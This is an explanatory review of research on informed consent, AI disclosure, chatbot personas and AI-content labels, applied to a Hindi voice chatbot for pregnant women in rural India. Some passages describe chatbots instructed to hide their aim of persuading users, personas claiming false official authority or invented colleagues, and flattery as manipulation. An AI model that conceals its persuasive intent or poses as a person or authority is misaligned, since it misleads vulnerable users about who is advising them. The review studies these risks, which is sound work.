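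The size of the gap is less certain than the main result suggests. In an earlier pilot with the same questionnaire, a full answer in a person's own words earned five points, a correct choice from a list usually earned three, and "I don't know" earned one. If the trial used the same scoring, a score of 64% does not mean that people answered 64% of the questions correctly. The published table also gives medians of 68 for men and 67 for women in the video group. If those are percentages, the median for the whole group cannot be 64. The table may list raw points, but the paper doesn't say so.

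The paper's text and table disagree about schooling. According to the text, people with formal education understood significantly more, but in the table they scored lower than people without it, at 66.5 against 70 in the video group and 40 against 45 in the comparison group. A further analysis that accounted for sex, age and other differences found no clear effect of schooling. Too few participants had been to school for the trial to show whether schooling matters, but it does show that people without it can learn a good deal from a spoken and acted explanation.

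Women did worse than men, and after adjustment their odds of reaching the median score were less than a third of men's. In the table, the gap appears smaller with the video (one point) than with the usual procedure (six points), though the trial did not test that difference.

It is also unclear why the video worked. It added pictures and acted scenes, but it also gave every viewer the same explanation, while the quality of the spoken version depended on the field worker's skill. Researchers had worked in the area for more than 60 years, so people there may have found the subject easier to understand than people new to research would.

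The pilot described in *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues, 2014) had less encouraging results. All 42 volunteers liked the video, and about 70% found it easy to follow. They scored well on the risks and on the voluntary nature of the study. But on one of the two questions about randomisation, the average score was 0.02 points. With one point given for "I don't know", that works out as one person who said they didn't know and 41 who answered wrongly. Nearly everyone had misunderstood how the trial would assign treatments without realising it.

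### The chance to ask questions

In the Gambia, one focus group member preferred "face-to-face talking" to a video because they could ask about anything unclear, and another found the repetition boring. But ten people had refused to be assigned at random and insisted on seeing the video, probably because friends or relatives had told them about it.

*Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial* (Ditai, Kanyago and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of telling pregnant women in rural Uganda about a study of hand gel for preventing infections in newborns. A researcher read the information sheet aloud to 10 women, talked 11 others through a flip chart of pictures and short text, and showed nine a video on a phone. Two days later the women answered five questions about the study. Average scores were 77 out of 100 for reading aloud, 85 for the flip chart and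 93 for the video, although the paper's summary lists the flip chart as the best method. With so few women, the differences could easily be chance, and the researchers used one method a week instead of assigning women at random.

The women's preferences were clearer than their scores. After seeing all three methods, 19 of the 30 chose the flip chart. They liked the pictures, and one said she could interrupt with a question, which she couldn't do with the video. The video had no acted scenes, only someone reading the information like a newsreader, so the result is weak evidence about Gambian-style videos.

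The individual answers are more useful to anyone writing a notice. All 30 women remembered that the gel contained alcohol and that 10 villages were taking part, but only 20 remembered that they should tell the village health worker once they had given birth, which was one of the few things they had to do.

Older evidence also favours conversation. In the report on the pilot, Afolabi and colleagues describe a review of consent experiments in which longer discussions and better-designed forms clearly raised comprehension, while the gain from multimedia was small enough to be due to chance. The experiments took place in countries where most people read well, and some of the "multimedia" was just a consent form on a screen. These differences may explain why the Gambian video did so much better. On Pemba Island in Tanzania, Palmeirim, Mohammed and colleagues (2021) also found that a spoken session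 worked significantly better than a form alone (*Evaluation of two communication tools, slideshow and theater, to improve participants’ understanding*).

### Forgetting and correcting

People forget even a good explanation. Afolabi and colleagues estimated that participants would fall to half of their first score after a median of 67 days with the video and 41 days with the usual procedure. The last test was on day 28, so both estimates depend on people continuing to forget in much the same way after that. Half of the video group's first score is only 32%, which is lower than the comparison group's score on the first day. People may forget faster in ordinary life, because these participants had answered the same questions up to five times in a month, which probably helped them remember.

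Researchers running a tuberculosis trial in Botswana repeatedly checked whether participants understood it. In *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011) analysed 5,555 true-or-false quizzes from 1,835 people. To join the trial, people had to answer at least 16 of 20 questions correctly. Those who failed went over the study again with a nurse and retook the quiz, and 25 people who failed twice could not take part.

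The correction works as it does in teach-back. However, a true-or-false quiz is a weaker check because people can guess or repeat a phrase they do not understand. Chaisson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that asking people to explain in their own words reveals more.

On the first attempt, 80% passed, and nearly all the rest passed on the second. At the next quiz, six months to about two years later, the pass rate had fallen to 63%. It then rose to 72% and 76% as nurses went over the material again. This rise is encouraging for teach-back, but there was no comparison group without quizzes. Pass rates may also have risen because people who understood the study were more likely to stay in it, or because participants got used to the questions. Those who had needed a second attempt at the start were more likely to fail later, even after being corrected.

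By the second quiz, participants did better than at the start on questions about urine samples and blood tests, but worse on whether the drug could cause nausea or liver damage and on what a placebo was. This is probably because regular clinic visits kept reminding them of the samples and tests, while most of them never saw any liver damage.

### Translation and the people who explain

One question in the Botswana quiz was meant to say that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage, but the Setswana version said that the medicine would help protect the liver. All eight people who later checked the translation read it that way, and five also read the words for "sugar pill", the quiz's term for a placebo, as "diabetes pill". The researchers noticed only when they analysed the answers.

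The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the text back into the original language so that researchers can compare the two versions. It can catch a reversed meaning like the one about the liver, but it often misses words that are correct and still give the wrong impression. Hanrahan, Sexton and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 researchers and ethics committee members from eight countries for *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation*. Several worked in languages with no ready word for "virus", "placebo" or "DNA". One explained that "you can withdraw from the study any time" makes the researchers sound as if they don't take their own study seriously. The sentence is accurate and would pass a back-translation check, but it could put people off the study without telling them much about their rights.

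Some ethics committees dislike everyday speech, although participants may understand it better than official language. Dialect matters too. About a tenth of the volunteers in the Gambian pilot wanted changes to the Fula version, which was in a dialect that local listeners did not generally accept. Busisiwe and colleagues report that researchers in Kenya wrote a dictionary of research terms with local communities to avoid such problems. Translation also affects length. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* describes a consent video for young people that ran for just over 7 minutes in English and almost 12 in Ndebele.

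Who explains the research also matters. *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* (Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues, 2008) found better consent in a South African trial where participants had more schooling and staff had more experience. *A qualitative study on aspects of consent for genomic research* (Bukini, Mbekenga and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews in Tanzania, concluded that poor comprehension was perhaps mostly due to how researchers gave the information, and that researchers had used low literacy as a "scapegoat". Yet Busisiwe and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that most measured how participants performed, while few looked at how well researchers communicated.

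A good relationship with staff can help people ask questions, but it can also make it hard to say no. Tam and colleagues suggest that patients in poorer countries may not dare to refuse or leave because they fear their doctor's disapproval, as the Gambian participant quoted earlier did. Trials often bring in a witness to protect people who cannot read. One researcher told Hanrahan and colleagues that three or four times a witness had said a person did not understand, and the team had left that person out. However, it is unclear how witnesses judge understanding, and they may push their own views.

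### From trials to chatbots

The Gambian trial is good evidence that women who cannot read can understand an explanation. It also suggests that people grasp what will happen to them more easily than the hidden procedure behind it. A language model's way of choosing words is like randomisation, because both involve chance that nobody can see. For the pregnancy chatbot, a message about what the wife should do, such as checking any medicine with the visiting ASHA, is therefore likely to be remembered better than one about how the software works. Given the Ugandan results, the company should still test whether women remember the instruction.

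Therapeutic misconception may have a counterpart with chatbots too. The wife might hear a kind, fluent answer about her pregnancy and assume it comes from someone who has considered her case, when the program's only information about her is what she has just said. None of these consent studies tested this, so it is a guess, but the company could easily check it by asking women who they think is answering.

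The differences are large, however. The Gambian participants sat in a quiet room with a trained assistant and watched a 19-minute video about a study they were about to join. The chatbot's message lasts half a minute and may play while the wife is cooking. If she misunderstands it, no nurse goes over it again and no witness notices. She can ask the chatbot what it meant, which the video didn't allow, but the reply comes from the same program whose mistakes the message is about.

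People invited to join a trial also have one main decision to make, whether to take part, and staff watch for harm once they have joined. Chatbot users have to decide whether to rely on each answer. The consent studies give little help with that because they tested whether people knew facts about a study, and their results do not show whether people who understood more made better decisions.

Forgetting matters more when people use the chatbot often. Suppose the wife hears the message once and then asks two questions a week for 30 weeks. If she forgot it at the rate the Gambian researchers estimated for their video, she would already have lost half of what she had learned when she asked about 40 of her 60 questions. The Botswana results suggest that ordinary use would not refresh her memory, since she sees the chatbot answer every time but rarely finds out that it was wrong. However, the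 company can repeat the relevant part of the message when she is deciding whether to follow an answer, which trial staff can rarely do.

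## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

A warning about mistakes will puzzle the wife in the pregnancy example if she thinks a nurse is answering her, so the company has to start by telling her that she is talking to a machine. This takes only one sentence, but her understanding of it will depend on what she already believes about machines, and she will weigh it against the chatbot's name, picture and way of talking.

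### What new users take AI to be

For *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 ASHAs in rural Uttar Pradesh by phone in the summer of 2020. Each woman had first watched a short Hindi video in which a health worker points her phone's camera at a sick baby and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. None of them could say what artificial intelligence was. When asked how the app might work, nine guessed that it looked for symptoms through the camera, and ten compared it with the way they diagnose pneumonia themselves. Four likened AI to human intelligence, including one who said, "It works the same way as our brain."

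Those are sensible guesses, but the women also thought the app was more reliable than the video justified. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, yet 17 of them said they would trust it. One explained, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Another pointed out that a machine can measure a fever exactly, while a hand can only feel that the child is hot. Six would believe the app over their own diagnosis. Fifteen expected to notice if the app was wrong, and only one considered that she might not.

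The interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, and the women had only seen the app in a video. Still, their answers suggest a problem with the wording of notices. Companies tell users "you are talking to a machine" partly to make them careful, but a woman who thinks of thermometers when she hears "machine" may take the notice as a reason to trust the chatbot.

Larger studies from richer countries suggest a different reason for enthusiasm. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports, from seven studies, that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. In one, 234 students took a 25-question test, and the lower scorers were more inclined to let a chatbot write their assignments. Low scorers rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and feared it more, but they were also more likely to find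 it magical and to feel awe. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

That reversal fits badly with the ASHAs' trust in the app as a measuring instrument, so the two studies probably describe different beliefs. A chatbot that talks warmly about pregnancy seems more like magic than like a thermometer, though someone could easily believe it is both.

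The link between knowing little about AI and using it more is also less general than the original paper's title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the only one of the seven studies that asked participants (401 people) which AI tools they had used. People who knew more about AI were clearly less likely to have tried image generators, health apps and similar products. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and statistically significant only with some choices of control variables. The original paper also compares 27 countries, but it measures a country's AI literacy largely by its AI jobs, programming activity and coursework, which are poor measures of what a villager knows.

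The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people with less education are generally less enthusiastic about AI. Both findings can be true, since schooling and knowledge of AI are different. This research doesn't show whether the wife will be eager or wary, because everyone who took Tully and colleagues' tests could read them.

Companies have a reason not to dispel the impression that AI is magic. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests that stressing this "magic" can encourage people to adopt AI, but may also lead them to overestimate what it can do.

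### What changes when people learn that it is a bot

The largest reported drawback of disclosure comes from sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* describes a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers were not told it was a bot. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, customers who knew were curt and bought less because they thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

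An experiment in the summer of 2026 found that telling people content was AI-generated had almost no effect on how far a chatbot shifted their opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat in writing with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. European law now requires roughly this kind of notice. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved towards the bot's position by 12.6 points without the notice and 13.1 points with it. The notice also didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the bot.

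The difference probably comes from what people knew beforehand. At least 98% of the British participants in every group, including the one with no notice, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the notice added nothing for them. The sales customers heard a voice on the phone, and many presumably took it for a person's. A voice is a poor guide to whether the speaker is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners who judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, all of which speech programs can now imitate.

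The wife also hears a voice and has little experience of chatbots, so she probably has more in common with the sales customers than with the British participants. She may well not know she is talking to a machine until she gets the notice, which would make the notice more useful than the British result suggests, but also more likely to put her off.

How likely the wife is to hang up depends on what she wants from the call. A sales call interrupts people who did not ask for it, whereas she starts the conversation because she has a question. Job applicants are a closer comparison. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studied 70,000 applicants for real jobs, who were interviewed by either a human recruiter or an AI voice. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* reports that 3.2% of candidates ended the AI interview because they disliked dealing with AI, while 8% dropped out because the system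 failed. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Someone who needs a job has a strong reason to stay on the line, but so does a pregnant woman with a worrying symptom at night. If people want a service, bad speech recognition may drive away more of them than being told they are talking to a machine.

Users also have to believe the notice. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), 790 people talked to a chatbot that asked them to donate to charity, and the researchers varied whether they disclosed that it was a bot. The stated identity made no clear difference to donations, but some people suspected it was false. Among those who believed it, people who knew they were talking to a bot were less likely to donate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites evidence that some users ignore an AI label and still believe they are talking to a human. It also cites studies in which people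 trusted advice less when they knew it came from a machine, and others in which they trusted it more. Disclosure therefore does not reliably make users cautious.

Telling people what the bot was for had a much clearer effect in the British experiment. A third group saw the same notice plus the bot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They also thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative. Because this group saw the bot's aim, its method and the order to conceal all together, the experiment cannot show which part mattered. The participants also read well and knew what a chatbot was.

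Still, the result suggests that the pregnancy chatbot's introduction should include who runs it and why. If a company that sells vitamin drinks pays for the service, that fact is more useful to the wife than the word "AI". If the company only wants to answer questions, there is less to reveal, and revealing it probably won't reduce persuasion as much.

### Names, pictures and manner

A chatbot's persona is the name, picture and manner that make it seem like a person. The company may play a notice once to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but they encounter the persona in every answer.

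Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems*, tested a Hindi voice chatbot for farming questions with five people in India who read little and had never used a voice assistant. The chatbot had four versions, which all drew on the same answers. "Arun" had a male voice and no introduction, while "Raju" and "Rani" had cartoon faces and greeted people by name. The five liked Raju and Rani best and said the faces and greetings made the chatbot feel more human and trustworthy. However, whenever a version failed to understand a question, they rated their trust in it as low, regardless of its face. A study of five users is weak evidence, but it suggests that faces and greetings win people's trust before they have seen how well the chatbot works.

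People may also tell a chatbot more about themselves if it has a human face. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), people revealed more to a chatbot with a human-like picture than to one with a less human picture or none. If the pregnancy chatbot shows a smiling nurse, the wife may tell it things she would not tell a computer, and the company keeps what she says.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a discussion. People who saw the assistant as more like a person also tended to trust its intentions more, but not reliably its ability or integrity. This is a correlation, because the experiment varied how many functions the assistant displayed, not how human it looked. Showing three functions instead of one made people think it could do more things, but did not reliably make them think it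 was more intelligent.

Telling users that a chatbot is a machine does not stop its friendliness from affecting them. *Exploring consumers response to text-based chatbots in e-commerce* (2024) found that friendliness affected customers' trust more, and empathy less, when a shop disclosed that its chatbot was a bot. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes users who became attached to Replika, an app that openly offers an "AI friend", even though they knew it was not human.

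### Four personas with the same advice

The best evidence on personas and reliance comes from the 61 ASHAs whom Wadhwa and colleagues met one at a time in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. They made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same health advice under different identities:

- **The plain persona**, "Info-Bot", had a picture of a robot and an impersonal tone.
- **The colleagues persona**, "ASHA-Bot", showed a group of ASHAs and cited what most of them did, as in "84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth".
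- **The friend persona**, "ASHA-Friend-Bot", told stories about named colleagues, such as "Radhika, an ASHA in your area".
- **The health-department persona**, "Health-Dept-Bot", used the department's emblem and quoted its guidelines.

Every persona's name, as the paper gives it in English, contains the word "Bot", but that made little difference to who people thought was speaking. In a pilot, five other ASHAs all identified the friend persona as a fellow ASHA and the health-department persona as the government.

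Each woman in the main study compared the four personas in two pairs and chose a favourite from each pair. She then accepted or rejected the advice in four exchanges, two about clear-cut matters such as vaccine dates and two about contested ones, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth. The paper gives the results as percentages, so the counts below are the whole numbers that fit those percentages.

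| Persona | Chosen as favourite | Clear-cut: right advice followed | Clear-cut: wrong advice followed | Contested: right advice followed | Contested: wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 53 of 61 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Colleagues | 36 of 61 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Plain | 22 of 61 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
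| Health department | 11 of 61 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The women liked the friend persona best and followed almost all of its wrong advice. They liked the health-department persona least and rejected nearly all of its wrong advice, but still followed most of its correct advice.

The 9% is much less certain than it looks, because it appears to rest on one wrong answer followed out of 11. A 95% confidence interval for one in 11 runs from about 2% to 38%. If two more women had said yes, the figure would have been 27%. The interval for the friend persona's 90% runs from about 70% to 97%. The two ranges don't overlap, so the gap between these personas is very probably real, though its size is uncertain. The contested questions show a gap in the same direction. Together, the ASHAs followed 2 of the health-department persona's 25 wrong answers and 34 of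 the friend persona's 36.

The researchers drew the questions at random, and one cell had only 11 wrong answers, so easy mistakes may have ended up there by chance. The paper also prints identical regression results for the clear-cut and the contested questions, so they cannot count as separate confirmations. Every exchange was a still image with one question and one reply. Over weeks of real use, a friendly voice might come to seem scripted, or an official one might become so familiar that users no longer pause over it.

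In the interviews, one ASHA said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew. "That's how I saw the mistake," she said. Another had read a false claim that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the message said a colleague from her health centre had given the same advice, so she assumed the rules had changed.

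The friend persona also had an advantage, because several ASHAs found it easier to ask about menstruation, vaginal discharge or family planning when the chatbot sounded like a colleague. One said that a doctor or the official bot made her feel judged. Another recalled a supervisor scolding her in front of 15 other ASHAs over a typing error, after which she stopped asking about her mistakes. A stern chatbot might protect women from wrong answers partly by discouraging them from asking questions. The experiment couldn't measure that, because the researchers supplied the questions.

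The plain persona deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It had a robot's picture and no human touches, so of the four personas it came closest to telling users that a machine was answering. The ASHAs still followed more than half of its wrong advice.

### Borrowing official authority

If a company responds to the table by putting a government emblem on its chatbot, the emblem will imply that the government stands behind the answers. That is false unless the department runs the service or checks what it says. In the experiment, even the wrong advice came with phrases like "According to Rajasthan Health Department guidelines". The researchers told each woman at the end of her session that some answers had been false and that the messages did not come from the department or from other ASHAs, but a company cannot take back every false answer this way.

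The emblem may also work differently on patients. The ASHAs had trained on the department's guidelines, and the official tone reminded some of them of that training, so they had something to check the advice against. The wife has no such training, so an official voice might persuade her to obey even when it gives the wrong date for the BCG vaccine. Nobody has tested these personas on patients, but the study gives some support for this worry. Newer ASHAs were somewhat more open to the health-department persona, which they explained partly by their trust in formal authority.

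*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classes simulated authority as a manipulative pattern, along with flattery and other tactics. In the study, 34 people saw pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily noticed false authority but often missed politeness and flattery, which seemed like normal chatbot behaviour. People would probably notice less in daily use, when they have no neutral reply for comparison. The finding suggests that a friendly persona can be more dangerous than an authoritative one because people don't think to guard against friendliness.

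A company can draw on official authority honestly by citing an official source for a specific answer instead of presenting the chatbot as official. If the program takes the BCG date from the government's vaccine schedule, it can tell the wife so, and the ASHA can check. An emblem in the profile picture makes every answer look official, including those generated without an official source. It is unknown whether naming a true source would make people pause as the official persona did.

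Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a more elaborate chatbot that talks like a friend while people explore and switches to an official voice for doses and referrals. They also propose combining the two, with a story about Radhika followed by the department's guideline. The sudden change of voice could make the wife think a different person is now answering. The story is also a lie unless Radhika exists and gave that advice, even if the guideline is good.

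### Conversational tone and checking

People can trust a chatbot more than they should even when they know it is a machine. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State University. The researchers told 477 people they were testing a new AI health assistant, so everyone knew a machine was answering. Each participant sent it one sample question and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who got a more conversational version found the information more credible than those who got a drier one.

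The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and pressing it was required for some and optional for others. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of those who had a choice pressed the button, and trust fell only among people who pressed it. Those who chose to press it may already have been more doubtful, but this does not apply to those who had to.

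The study measured what people believed, not what they would do about their health, and its participants could read the screen. The lesson for the pregnancy chatbot is that a check changed people's minds and a passive sign did not. Instead of pressing a button, the wife could ask the ASHA, which requires no reading. But she has to wait for a visit, so this won't help at night.

Tone is also easier to change than people's habits. The company can make the chatbot polite and easy to follow without having it laugh, sympathise or claim to remember its own pregnancy. Some women will find it less pleasant, and some may ask fewer questions. The ASHAs' comments about feeling judged are a reason to keep the wording kind, particularly on embarrassing subjects, but kind wording doesn't have to suggest that the answer comes from a friend.

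### A spoken line for the pregnancy chatbot

In English, the identity part of the company's Hindi message could run:

> This voice comes from a computer. No doctor, nurse or ASHA is answering you. A private company runs this service to answer questions about pregnancy.

The message takes about ten seconds. It names the people the wife might otherwise imagine she is talking to, because "not a nurse" is easier to picture than "artificial intelligence". It uses the word "computer" instead of "machine" to avoid the comparison with a thermometer, but some women may believe that computers never make mistakes either. The company should therefore test both words and give the warning about mistakes immediately afterwards. If the company earns money from a product it recommends, the last sentence has to include that.

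The rest of the chatbot must not suggest that it is a person. It should have a name that describes the service, not a woman's name, and no photograph of a nurse. A pleasant female voice is acceptable, and all five users in Aribandi and colleagues' study found one easier to understand, but the company shouldn't invent a life story for it. This is slightly harder in Hindi than in English, because many first-person verbs show whether the speaker is male or female. A chatbot that says "I can tell you" in Hindi therefore presents itself as a woman or a man. The company can often avoid this by phrasing answers without "I", as in "the vaccine is due at birth".

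The clearest sign that the line had failed would be the wife telling her mother-in-law that "the nurse on the phone" gave her a date, or asking the voice when it can visit. Calling it *didi* (elder sister) would prove little, since people can be polite to a machine. She might also say correctly that a computer answered, but add that this is why the answer must be right. She would have understood the line but drawn the opposite of the intended lesson, and the company would find out only by asking why she believed the answer. The line could also drive women away. If many stop after hearing it and never ask a question, the company should try another wording before it concludes that telling the truth loses too many users.

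Asking whether she remembers the message would not settle any of this, because 29.5% of the people in the British experiment who saw no AI notice later remembered seeing one. It is better to play her an answer and ask her, not the husband who set up the phone, who she thinks gave it.

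## Labelling text, pictures and video made with AI

A notice at the start of a chat reaches only the people who open the chat. Suppose the wife asks the pregnancy chatbot about iron tablets, and her niece forwards the spoken answer to a family WhatsApp group. An aunt who plays it hears a confident voice but isn't told that it's a computer's. To reach her, the company has to attach a label to the recording itself. Some laws now require such labels, and many platforms already put them on pictures and videos, which most of the research has studied.

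### Two jobs for one label

*Labeling AI-generated content* separates two reasons for labelling. A platform may want to show people how content was made, or to stop them from being misled. The paper notes that the second aim doesn't necessarily depend on whether anyone used AI.

A clinic might post the correct vaccine dates with an AI-generated picture of a mother and baby, while a scammer posts a false story with a real photograph of a hospital. The platform should label the clinic's picture as AI-generated and warn people that the scammer's story is false. If it only labels AI-generated pictures, and people read that label as a warning, they will doubt the clinic and believe the scammer.

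The phrase "AI-generated" also doesn't make clear what the AI did. It covers both a recording in which a program invented every word and one in which it read out a doctor's text. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives too little information and can lead people to misunderstand how the content was made. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate because they assumed that AI had done all the work, though they didn't equate "AI-generated" with "false".

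### How much the wording matters

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw a label in a small banner under the picture. After an unrelated task, everyone rated how much they believed the post's claim.

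| Message in the label | Change in belief (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Made with AI | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| False, according to fact-checkers | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| Made with AI, and could mislead people | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

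The first three rows come from one experiment and the last two from the other. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. If 100 people who saw no label stood in a line from least to most convinced, an average person who saw "made with AI" would stand at about place 44 instead of 50. An average person who saw the strongest label would stand at about place 37.

People evidently took even the plain AI label as a hint that the claim was false. That label did not clearly affect whether they would share the post, but the "false" and "manipulated" labels did reduce sharing. Participants found the AI labels more useful for understanding how someone had made the picture. Combining the two messages reduced belief the most, but neither message strengthened the other's effect.

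Every picture in the experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. The experiments can't show how the same labels would affect belief in true posts.

A label's wording also has to keep its meaning in translation. MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a study in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. People linked "AI generated" with the use of AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it. But "artificial" suggested human involvement to Chinese speakers and automation to speakers of English, Portuguese and Spanish, according to MIT Sloan. The Indian participants seem to have answered in English, since Hindi is not among these languages. A Hindi label that uses *kritrim*, the usual word for "artificial", could be misread because the word can also mean "feigned".

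### True content loses belief

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on an ordinary news article instead of a hoax. In mid-2024 they showed an article about universal basic income, on a page that looked like BBC News, to 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. For about half of them, the article ended with a round "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

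The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in six rating it a point lower. Readers were also slightly less interested in learning about the policy. Their support for the policy and their general worry about misinformation didn't change.

Half of the participants first read a few lines explaining what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. The published estimates imply that the label lowered scores by roughly 0.08 points for these participants and 0.24 for the others. Wang and colleagues had expected the explanation to make the label do more damage, not less. They suggest that it made AI seem more normal, so the label surprised people less.

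That could mean that newcomers to AI will distrust labelled content most, but it might not hold for the wife's family. The British readers who doubted the article presumably had some idea that chatbots make things up. Several ASHAs interviewed in Uttar Pradesh thought an app was trustworthy because it was a machine. A label could make a false message more convincing to someone who shares that view.

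Altay and Gilardi also found that the label reduced belief in both true and false headlines, including those that people had written. But other results are less clear. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, published in September 2026, describes a review by Licenji and Hoxha of 47 studies on AI in news. Only ten of those studies isolated the effect of telling readers that AI was used, and they showed no consistent loss of trust. Where labels do reduce trust in true content, the effect therefore seems to be small, and it depends on the publisher, the subject and the audience.

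People can rate a message as less accurate and still be persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), AI-written arguments about public policies shifted the views of 1,601 Americans by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI model had written the argument didn't make it less persuasive. Policy support was also unchanged in the British study, and a similar notice made almost no difference to persuasion in the British chatbot experiment.

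### Unlabelled content gains it

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that looked for both side effects. In it, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 posts. Twelve posts had AI pictures and twelve had pictures made by people, and each set had six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, the second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and the third saw the same labels, but one in three was wrong.

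The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI pictures. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it had none. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with real photographs, which had no label.

Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this by converting the shares of true and false claims a person believed to positions on the normal curve, then subtracting the value for false claims from the value for true ones. Someone who cannot tell them apart scores zero, and someone who believes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones scores about 0.51. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

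The participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim instead of thinking harder about it. They knew their task was to find false claims, so people scrolling for pleasure might react differently. The researchers also had to rewrite false captions to get enough true posts with AI pictures, so those posts were partly artificial.

The gain for unlabelled posts resembles the "implied truth effect", which other researchers found with fact-checking labels. When a platform marks some posts as disputed, people assume that the rest have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy, so a company can't count on an explanation to remove it. There is less evidence of the effect for AI labels. Altay and Gilardi found no such gain for unlabelled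 headlines, possibly because they tested text instead of pictures.

Labels are missing often enough to matter. People can lose the record of a file's origin by taking a screenshot or sharing the file through an app that removes the record. Anyone who wants to deceive can leave the label off. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, 67.3% of people who had seen only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures. Still, 75.7% of everyone who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

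### People the trials left out

Most of this evidence comes from people in rich countries who read well enough to complete an online survey. Only 19 of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' 1,354 participants had a tenth-grade education or less. Wittenberg and colleagues found only small, inconsistent differences by digital literacy, but their participants were all Americans who could answer questions in English on a screen.

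No trial appears to have tested AI labels with people who cannot read, or a spoken label or wordless icon with people who have little schooling. The study in five countries asked people what words mean and did not test whether a label changes what they believe or do. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups thought labels would be especially valuable for elderly relatives and others who know little about technology, but this benefit is unconfirmed.

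Researchers can run large randomised trials on misinformation in rural India. *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (Masih, 2025) describes one with more than 13,500 students in 583 villages in Bihar, though it tested classroom lessons on judging information rather than labels.

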